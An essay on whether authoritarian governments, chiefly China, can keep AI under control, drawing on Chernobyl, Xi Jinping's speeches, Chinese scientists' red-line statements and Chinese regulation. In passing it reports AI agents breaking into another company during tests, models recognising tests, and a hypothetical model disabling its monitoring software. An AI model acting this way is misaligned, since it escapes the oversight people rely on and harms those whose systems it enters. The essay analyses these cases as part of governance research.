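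They give the early response to COVID-19 as an example. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China's central government paid for an online system so that it would receive reports of disease quickly. When a new illness appeared in Wuhan, local officials did not use the system and kept the information from the central government. They punished Li Wenliang, the doctor who first reported a contagion like SARS, and repeated that there were "no new cases" until important political meetings had ended.

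The essay argues from illustrations and does not measure how deluded autocrats are or how much AI contributes. It also predates the AI agents of 2026, which can collect information themselves. Some of its evidence suggests that rulers can learn. Xi Jinping praised his campaign against rural poverty as a success for big data, but he later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city flats to improve the figures, and he questioned the use of uniform targets. Finding out late may be acceptable for an ordinary policy, but an AI system that was hiding its mistakes could do a lot of damage before the ruler learned of them.

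### Chernobyl

The Soviet regime had strong reasons to keep a technology as dangerous as nuclear power under control, but it failed to do so at the Chernobyl power station, where a reactor exploded in April 1986. The reactor's emergency shutdown system contributed to the explosion.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type. Its operators could slow the nuclear reaction by lowering control rods into the core, and in an emergency they could lower all of them at once. But under some conditions the rods briefly increased the reaction as they went in. Engineers measured and recorded this effect in December 1983, during tests at two reactors, including Chernobyl's fourth unit. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the effect triggered the explosion of that unit a little over two years later. Plans to upgrade the reactors existed, but the authorities carried them out very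 slowly or not at all.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, regulations told the operators to shut the reactor down if the margin of control rods fell below 15. The Soviet authorities had added that limit after a 1975 accident at the Leningrad station, and the staff thought its purpose was to keep power evenly distributed through the core. They did not know that at low margins the emergency shutdown system could increase the reactor's power, and nothing in the reactor's documentation mentioned it. The shutdown procedure and the rule about when to use it gave them false confidence.

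Fear explains part of this. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy had raised concerns about the design in the early 1970s. According to the historian David Marples, quoted in Russian Life (2016), at least one official lost his job for trying to draw attention to the defects. This presumably discouraged others from speaking up.

But some warnings did reach the top. In February 1979, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, warned the Communist Party's Central Committee that poor construction work at the station could lead to "failures and accidents" (Andropov 1979, *Shortcomings in the Construction of the Chernobyl AEhS*). Acting on the memorandum would not have fixed the control rods, because it concerned the building of the second unit. The power ministry ordered closer checks on construction, but its reply, reproduced in ibiblio's *Construction Flaws*, assured the leadership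 that the station was "operating successfully". A separate KGB report named Chernobyl as one of the three most dangerous nuclear stations because its reactors had no room for a protective shell, and a reader underlined that passage. The leadership could evidently receive bad news from the secret police, but it then asked the ministry responsible for the problem to assess it.

After the explosion at Chernobyl, the station's director reported that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The first official report to the Politburo added that nobody needed to evacuate the nearby city. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes both claims, along with a secret letter in which Vladimir Gubarev told the Central Committee that the radiation in the city had been evident within an hour. Local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow, which was relying on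 the incorrect report. Within days, the Politburo heard that the reactor was practically destroyed.

On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted exposure to radiation tenfold, and in special cases fiftyfold. By 12 May more than 10,000 people were in hospital, but soon afterwards hospitals began discharging patients en masse. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and parliamentary deputy who obtained the secret records, thinks the new limits explain the sudden recovery. If she is right, the figures that reached the Politburo improved because officials had changed the definition of illness.

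Soviet leaders had a motive to prevent nuclear accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo that another accident or two like Chernobyl would be worse than total nuclear war. Yet the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes deficiencies in how the whole Soviet nuclear industry regulated and managed safety. One disaster cannot show that autocracies are worse at managing safety, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima happened in democracies.

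### Wanting control and having it

A regime can want control more than its rivals do and still have less of it. Suppose an AI system has ten serious faults. An autocrat insists on repairing every fault he hears about, but his engineers are frightened and report only three. An elected leader is less concerned and acts on only 60% of reports, but she hears about eight faults. She therefore repairs about five, compared with his three. To catch up, he would have to make it safe for his engineers to report the rest. Demanding more control would not help, because he already repairs every fault he hears about.

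Companies show that fear is not the only obstacle to accurate reporting. OpenAI took ten weeks to stop its agents because the staff who saw parts of the problem did not understand what they were seeing, and there is no sign that anyone kept quiet to avoid punishment. Accurate reporting is also harder with AI than it was with reactors. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers can miss a dangerous capability before release. An honest engineer may then mistakenly report that a dangerous model is safe.

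The cases differ more in what happened next. Hugging Face could announce the break-in without anyone's permission, whereas the records of the Politburo's Chernobyl group stayed secret until 1991. Yaroshinskaya had to copy them on a newspaper's photocopier, and she kept the original of the first one and put a copy back in the safe.

This also makes it hard to compare how well different regimes control AI. The data on fallen leaders cover more than two thousand people, while the data from Sania and colleagues cover six AI systems. Counting accidents would not help much yet. Nearly all the AI systems known to have broken into other organisations in 2026 came from American companies, but those companies build the most capable models, and their victims can complain in public. If a security ministry in an autocracy had a similar accident, the officials who knew about it would have good reasons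 to hide it from the public, and perhaps from the ruler.

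## What have China's leaders said about AI control?

China's leaders have called for "controllable" AI since at least 2018, usually without explaining what might go out of control. Xi Jinping was more specific in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that measures against "loss of control" needed constant improvement. This was apparently the first time he had used the term about AI in particular. He may have been worried about systems that disobey, but he also had political and diplomatic reasons to say it.

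Several of the main statements come from study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body. These take place roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), published by the state news agency Xinhua. An outside expert lectures on a single topic, Xi gives a speech, and Xinhua then publishes a summary, or readout. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 session, says the sessions give Xi a chance to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Xi's speeches are therefore partly instructions, and officials have to work out which kind of control he wants.

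| Date | Occasion | What the speaker or document asked for | Meaning of control the words support |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo session on AI | "Safe, reliable and controllable" AI | None in particular |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Controllable AI under human control, and no meddling in other countries' politics | Political control, and approval or correction in general terms |
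| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Oversight systems for AI safety | None in particular |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | Working brakes | Correction, loosely |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | Home-grown chips and software, and "safe, reliable and controllable" AI | Independence from foreign suppliers; the rest is unclear |
| November 2025 | Politburo session on the internet | A "clean and correct" atmosphere online | Political control |
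| January 2026 | Politburo session on future industries | Preparation for technology going out of control | Correction, but not of AI specifically |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Human control of AI and measures against loss of control | Correction, possibly approval |
| September 2026 | Article by the state security minister | Protection from hostile forces and foreign models | Political control, security against hackers, independence |
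| November 2026 | Xi to Donald Trump | AI "always" under human control | Approval or correction |

### "Controllable" before 2026

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, trace the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in DigiChina to the Politburo's 2018 session, four years before ChatGPT. Xi used the same words in April 2025. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the most notable thing about the 2025 readout was how little the message had changed. The readout did not mention large language models, agents or superintelligence, and the expert who lectured the Politburo specialised in computer vision.

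Wagner and Zhou saw a greater change. Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented", which no Chinese leader had done before, and the readout devoted a paragraph to safety instead of the usual sentence or two. He also asked for technology monitoring, early warning and an emergency response system. He did not mention a specific danger, and these measures would help as much against a flood of political rumours as against a misbehaving AI system.

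The word 可控, "controllable", appears in two different phrases in that readout. Xi wanted China's chips and basic software to be 自主可控, which DigiChina's editors explain as free of troublesome dependence on foreigners. A chip can therefore be 自主可控 and still run software that nobody can stop. CSET translates the phrase as "autonomously controllable", which an English reader might take to mean a machine that controls itself. The translation in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, is "autonomous, controllable", which is not much clearer.

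Xi then asked for AI itself to be 安全、可靠、可控, or "safe, reliable and controllable". But 安全 can mean either safe or secure, so even this phrase could refer to preventing accidents or to keeping out hackers. When Xi repeated the three words in Shanghai in 2026, the official English version was "safe, secure and controllable". Because the Chinese wording was the same, the missing "reliable" doesn't show that he had stopped caring about reliability, though the English texts alone might suggest it.

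Official documents from the same years are no more precise. In October 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a proposal by Xi that warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". It asks developers to keep AI under human control, but it also opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. The Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee in July 2024, promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". That could mean checking AI systems for banned opinions, security flaws or hidden objectives.

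At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying that a driver can't step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop both fast and steadily. In both comparisons, control makes speed possible, and neither man proposed slowing down. In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, rejected the assumption that the party would block superhuman AI because it might be uncontrollable. She expected the party to promote such systems as long as they were economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Her prediction fits the weak version of the self-interest argument better than the strong one, in which a regime accepts delay for the sake of control.

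Xi has also treated AI as a means of control. In November 2025 the Politburo held a session on what it calls online ecosystem governance, which includes censorship. He wanted internet platforms to spread "positive energy", the party's term for uplifting and politically acceptable content. In the introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), CSET concludes that Xi appears to see AI more as a help to the party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. This is consistent with his demand for controllable AI, since AI that ignores instructions would be of little use for censorship. But if he let fear of AI slow its adoption, he would give up some of that help.

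### What the summaries left out

In January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on future industries. In the readout, which appears in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi tells officials only to "guard against related risks". Later that year the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a fuller text of his speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). It lists three new kinds of risk that officials should prepare for: technology going out of control (技术失控), ethical failures, and the abuse of data.

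Xi was talking about other technologies as well as AI. The industries he wanted China to develop included biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines, so his phrase could apply to an escaped microbe as well as an escaped AI agent. Still, the episode shows the risk of reading too much into what a readout omits. For about four months, anyone relying on the official summary would have thought that Xi had not mentioned loss of control at all, and the April 2025 readout may have omitted something similar.

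The Shanghai speech of 17 July raised the same problem. Rebecca Arcesati, cited earlier on the word 可控, reads the speech as an explicit reference to 失控, "loss of control". Yet the English summary in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has only the promise that AI will be "always under human control". This could look like translators softening the Chinese for foreigners.

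The Chinese text of Xi's speech contains the words 防范失控的措施越要及时完善, roughly "the more promptly we must improve measures to guard against loss of control". The official English translation of the full speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), has "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and Xinhua published the same wording. Arcesati is therefore right. The ministry's summary omits the whole paragraph that contains the phrase, including a classical proverb, probably to save space.

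The Chinese phrase leaves open what people might lose control of. It could mean that a machine stops following its operators' instructions, or that the technology as a whole develops faster than governments can regulate it. The preceding clauses are about steering AI in a good direction and getting regulation right, which suits the second meaning. But elsewhere in the speech Xi calls for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity", which suits the first, since a tool does what its user wants.

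Arcesati thinks he most likely meant AI systems going wrong, but she doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment the way AI safety researchers do. She notes that an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgment and power. By that standard, a duty officer who approves four hundred patrols a shift without thinking has already lost some control, even if the software follows every instruction.

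### Inherent and secondary risks

Xi also told the conference to take seriously AI's 内生和衍生风险, officially translated as "inherent and secondary risks". Reuters translated the phrase as "intrinsic and derivative risks" in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). 内生 literally means growing from within, and 衍生 means derived from something else. Xi did not define either term, but Chinese technical writing gives some idea of what he meant.

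China's AI Safety Governance Framework, as summarised in Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, separates risks intrinsic to AI from those that arise when people apply it. The intrinsic risks include bias, poor interpretability (nobody can tell why the model produced an answer) and weak robustness (the model fails when conditions change). The engineer Wu Jiangxing uses 内生 ("intrinsic") similarly, for flaws that come with the way generative AI works, according to *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma 2026), a report on a cybersecurity conference. His examples are vulnerabilities in the computers that run a model and false statements that result from the statistics of its training data.

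In the imaginary city, police software would have an inherent fault if it invented an informer's report or learned to discard reports of disturbances. Riots over the resulting arrests, or a criminal's use of the system to find his victims, would presumably be secondary risks.

The inherent risks therefore include a system with aims of its own, but also ordinary mistakes. Arcesati treats the distinction as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in how models are designed, which seems fair. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the position of the phrase matters too. She notes in DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or list it with other topics. In Shanghai, AI safety was the second of Xi's four main points, and he had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier.

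### The security minister's list

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, published an article about AI in the internet regulator's magazine. His ministry is responsible for foreign intelligence and the secret police, so watching for threats to the party is part of his job. The first of the six major risks he listed was a threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (translated by Martin, 2026, in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen worried that "hostile forces" would use AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk.

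He also cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, but he did not claim that anyone had used them against China. According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he also said that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect secrets, and that countries that lead in AI might impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards.

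Chen's concerns match three of the five meanings of control. He wanted to keep hostile messages off the internet, hackers out of Chinese systems, and foreign companies from dominating the technology. In each case, the danger is people using AI against the party. Harari has a different fear, that a ruler's own AI might start to manage him. A minister of state security would be well placed to worry about this, since his officers handle the kind of information such an AI would depend on.

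Chen's article also gave little support to the idea that fear leads to restraint. Chen called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", according to the translation in Cowhig (2026), *2026*. Chen did want a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution saw the article as part of a wider view that Beijing must move faster to use AI to find vulnerabilities and defend itself. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thought it showed that China approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries. Dima (2026) reports both comments in *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*.

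The day before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay for slower AI development. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by criticising the increasingly grave tone of American warnings and calling for "open" and "inclusive" development, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so Guo had reasons unrelated to safety for disliking the essay.

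Xi raised human control of AI again when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a narrower account, saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Bessent's version is about human approval, while Xi's words could also cover the ability to correct or stop a system. Neither account explains how anyone would check that humans remain in control.

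### Worry, party control or diplomacy

Xi's January speech to the Politburo is the best evidence that he voices concern about losing control of AI in private as well as in public. The text printed in *Qiushi* refers to technology going out of control, but the officials who wrote the readout left that reference out. If the phrase had been meant mainly for foreigners, they would have had good reason to include it. The evidence is not conclusive, because *Qiushi* may have edited the speech before printing it.

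Xi spoke in Shanghai four days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in, so he was not reacting to that accident. Chinese regulators had already included a loss-of-control scenario in the Framework in 2024, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in a roadmap from China's leading AI standards body. The term seems to have reached Xi's speeches from specialists below him, but this doesn't tell us how much he shares their worry.

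Chen's article is the best evidence that "control" means control by the party. Bloomberg's reporters concluded that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. Xi's language also fits this reading, because "human control" does not specify which humans. The party claims leadership over everything in China, so an official could reasonably assume that Xi meant the party.

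A third explanation is that Xi wants China to lead global AI governance, and that talking about safety helps. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that he promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in 2025. He later announced in Shanghai that it had been set up. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places in AI over five years. Straight after promising to keep AI under human control, he criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security, presumably meaning American export restrictions. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the new organisation as a bid to compete with the United States and draw poorer countries towards Chinese technology.

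Lu connects the change in language to China's technical progress. She argues in DigiChina that leaders saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models were well behind. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders have more reason to show that they share the concerns of foreign governments and customers. But a country that builds more powerful models also has more reason to fear them. Either diplomacy or real worry would have led Xi to talk more about safety at about the same time, so the timing is not evidence for one over the other.

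Xi could easily have all three motives. The distinction matters only when they lead to different decisions. Suppose a Chinese company is about to release a model that always follows the party line. In a final test, the model disables the software that monitors it, and nobody outside China knows. Leaders worried about misbehaving systems would delay the release until the company fixed the model, even if that took several months. If they cared mainly about political control, they would have little objection to the release. If they cared mainly about China's reputation, they would want to know how likely foreigners were to find out.

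Outsiders will rarely see a decision like that, but they may see its effects. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules about what companies can publish. The content of the tests will be more informative than their number, since asking a model two thousand questions about Tiananmen checks political control, whereas trying to interrupt it during a long task checks whether anyone can stop it. Restrictions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might impose them out of fear of what the models could do or to keep the models from foreigners.

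## What do Chinese AI experts think about losing control?

In April 2025, the computer-vision specialist Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo on AI. Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that self-improving AI could lead to a loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The official summary of the April session doesn't mention such a warning from him, but these summaries leave a lot out.

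Several of China's best-known AI scientists share Zheng's worry, and some have signed proposals that would delay or block dangerous models. Others with good government connections oppose a general slowdown. The two groups disagree more about how much China should give up to keep AI under control than about whether AI could escape control.

### What the worried scientists signed

Since 2023, senior scientists from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Two of the four people who convened the first meeting, near Oxford, were Chinese, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. One was Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The other was Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

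At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They said no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. They also said no system should act to unduly increase its own power, or be able to keep misleading its designers and regulators about how close it is to crossing the other lines.

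The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Developers would have to show that their models would not cross a red line, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. AI developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In a discussion published by ChinaTalk, one signatory, Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, suggested a smaller share. He had heard that 95% of research spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety, and asked whether 10% or 15% of AI research spending should, since AI might lead to human extinction.

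IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which the scientists issued in Venice in September 2024, asked governments to agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, meaning warning signs that would trigger a response. The developer of a sufficiently capable model would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that could convince other scientists that the design was safe. Governments could forbid further training until independent experts approved it. The signatories also wanted research into ways for one country to check another's claims about its models.

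A safety case for something like the imaginary city's police software would be demanding. Besides reporting two thousand passed tests, the developer would have to explain why the software would not start discarding reports of disturbances in conditions nobody had tested.

The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about AI deception. A year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the signatories warned that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and were inclined to do so. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they asked for monitoring before and after release, red lines that an international body could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

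In London in April 2026, the scientists focused on misuse instead. They predicted that people with very limited resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted a legal compact under which certain levels of capability would trigger testing and a delayed release. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the later dangers governments should prepare for. Cyberattacks may have been more urgent, but they are also easier to raise with an authoritarian government, which already wants to keep powerful tools away from its opponents.

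The English text defines non-state actors as people and groups outside government who intend to misuse AI and are able to. The official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), defines them as anyone acting without government authorisation, from ideological, economic or other motives. A security official might well prefer the Chinese definition. But the difference may be accidental, since the translator also translated trillions of dollars and millions of lives as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

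The number of statements is a poor guide to the number of worried scientists, because some of the same people are involved in more than one. Judging by the affiliations that IDAIS lists, about 25 people working in mainland China signed at least one of its first four statements, and of them only Yao signed all four. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and three others from Chinese organisations on its steering committee, all in a personal capacity.

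The signatories include people from industry, such as the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research, but their signatures don't commit their companies to anything. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says visitors to the 2026 Shanghai conference heard that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority.

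### "Development is paramount"

In early December 2026, several senior Chinese experts discussed AI at a forum in Hong Kong. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently published essays about the speed of AI progress, and both said that their companies had slowed their work, but the panel was not persuaded. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, quotes Gao Wen as saying that "development is paramount". The speakers were scientists and scholars, not political leaders as the headline might suggest.

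Gao, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, argued that regulators should focus on making AI trustworthy and should not hold back progress over any single worry. The Russian site 72news.ru, citing the state agency TASS, presents this as a refusal to slow AI for fear of losing control, but the quotes from Gao refer only to concerns in general.

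Gao did accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is very close to loss of control. This exception could be very broad. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went well beyond what OpenAI had meant them to do, so a strict regulator might apply Gao's rule to some of the most capable models in the world. A lenient one might restrict almost nothing because it would wait for proof that a model had rewritten its goals.

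Xue Lan, who runs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance and moderated the session, also warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Suppose a company cannot tell whether its new model is able to change its own goals. Under the Beijing statement, which Xue signed, the company would have to show that the model would not cross a red line. Gao seems to want restrictions only where there is a specific danger, so the company could probably go ahead. Such cases are likely to become more common as models get better at recognising tests. The disagreement between Gao and Xue is therefore largely about the burden of proof, and it could matter a great deal even if they fear exactly the same thing.

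Gong Ke, executive president of an institute that studies China's AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that experts quoted in state media have gone further and called the American debate a way to contain China. Their suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

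Gong is less convincing on the technology. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and said that AI is an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable natural force. But people also built the Chernobyl reactor and lost control of it. And aircraft makers have to convince regulators that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, which is close to what the Venice signatories want from AI developers. Like the signatories, Gong did call for companies to be legally required to report incidents.

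Some Chinese experts used to support a pause. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reports that in 2023, several from the mainland and Hong Kong backed an open letter calling for a halt to work on models more advanced than GPT-4. They may not have been the same people who spoke in 2026, so it's possible that nobody changed their mind. But a pause in 2023 would mainly have stopped American companies, while by late 2026 it would have stopped Chinese ones too, which made it much harder for a Chinese scientist to support.

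### How advice reaches the leadership

The worried experts are not outsiders, and neither are those who oppose a slowdown.

| Expert | Position | View on control |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng Nanning | Lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025 | Self-improving AI could lead to loss of control |
| Gao Wen | Member of the national AI advisory committee; directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory | No general slowdown, but limits on systems that could exceed their design or change their goals |
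| Gong Ke | Executive president of an AI strategy institute | Evidence and markets should set the pace; companies must report incidents |
| Xue Lan | Heads Tsinghua's AI governance institute | Signed three of the first four IDAIS statements |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Signed three of the first four |
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Signed all of the first four |
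| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; served on a UN advisory body on AI | Signed three of the first four |
| Wei Kai | Directs AI research at a state telecommunications institute | Signed the Shanghai statement |

A Politburo lecturer speaks directly to China's leaders, but only on the subject they have chosen. A member of an advisory committee has a longer-lasting role, and the head of a large laboratory can offer expertise that officials lack. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the 2025 dialogue, and two of its researchers signed the statement. Its director, Zhou Bowen, took part but is not listed as a signatory.

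Fu Ying also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings existing institutions together to advise the government and represent China abroad. Its leaders have credibly claimed official support, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) could not determine its exact relationship to the government. As of mid-2025, the association did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself, so its members might have to warn officials about a dangerous model without having examined it.

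The IDAIS scientists have also met senior Chinese officials. After the Beijing meeting, officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by FAR.AI, one of the organisers. This is weak evidence of the officials' views, because organisers tend to report that their meetings went well and the officials could express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

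It is hard to tell from this whether experts influence the leadership, because two explanations fit the same evidence. Xi could have become more worried because people like Zheng explained the danger to him, or officials could have chosen Zheng because his views suited them.

### What an expert can say in public

Chinese scientists can talk about losing control of AI without defying the party, since Xi does so himself, but opposing official policy is riskier. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, attended the 2026 Shanghai conference and reports in DigiChina that officials and academics spoke carefully on stage.

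The Beijing statement is fairly good evidence of what its signatories believed. They warned about loss of control in March 2024, almost two years before Xi raised the subject with the Politburo, so they were not repeating his words. They also asked for international audits and for a third of research budgets to go to safety, which goes well beyond a general wish for "controllable" AI. A scientist who only wanted to please the leadership could have signed something vaguer, or nothing. But signing alongside famous foreign colleagues brings prestige, and several signatories work on AI safety and would benefit from more funding.

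Gong's remarks in Hong Kong are harder to interpret. In July he had told the Global Times that China's AI strategy rests on the principle that AI should benefit all humanity, and had set out the four main points of Xi's Shanghai speech (Lin and Chen, *From digital to embodied intelligence*). He may agree with official policy completely, but he would probably have said much the same thing if he had private doubts, so we can learn little about his own views from his opposition to a slowdown. His call for mandatory incident reporting is more informative, because it could embarrass Chinese companies as well as American ones.

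State media publish technical warnings. In Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*, Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, argues that fixing flaws after developers have built a system is increasingly inadequate, and that some models can already carry out attacks on their own. The article presents trustworthy AI as an advantage in global competition, which makes the warning easier to publish. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Andrew Yao similarly combined a warning about AI that is smarter than people with praise for Shanghai as a centre of AI governance.

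Accounts of Chinese opinion also vary with who is reporting. Xinhua's article on the Hong Kong forum covers the speeches by university leaders but leaves out the argument about slowing down. MIRI, an American group that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, collected Chinese statements in favour of cooperation in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Either source alone gives a very incomplete idea of Chinese opinion.

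Public statements can be even more misleading when one side mostly stays silent. Suppose 100 senior scientists are evenly split on whether China should slow AI development. If all 50 opponents say so publicly but only 5 of the 50 supporters do, a newspaper reader who counted the 55 opinions would conclude that about 9% of the scientists wanted a slowdown, when half did.

An anonymous survey could correct for this if the scientists believed it was anonymous. It would need separate questions on whether they think AI could escape human control and whether they would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk. Judging by what he said in Hong Kong, Gao might well answer yes to the first and no to the second.

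## Does China regulate and fund AI as if it feared losing control?

Chinese companies must test what a chatbot writes about politics before they can legally offer it to the public. No published rule appears to require them to test whether the model would hide its abilities or keep working after being told to stop. Regulators have described these dangers in growing detail since 2024, and state laboratories have begun to measure them, but almost everything the government has issued about them is non-binding.

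### What companies have to do

The main binding rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and not generate banned content, such as incitement to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

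TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests in a 2024 technical document. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The tests also include harmless questions, so that a chatbot that refuses everything cannot pass. Political goals are therefore part of what "AI safety" means in Chinese regulation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes key aspects of this approach as "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

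The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, which leaves a large gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal tests, so the measures would not have covered them even if a Chinese company had built them, though ordinary laws against hacking would have. The police software in the imaginary city would also be exempt, because residents do not use it.

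Officials deal with loss of control in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version on 9 September 2024, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. That version said it could not be ruled out that future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, The Straits Times reports. A September 2025 update added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily, and linked the framework to humanity's long-term survival.

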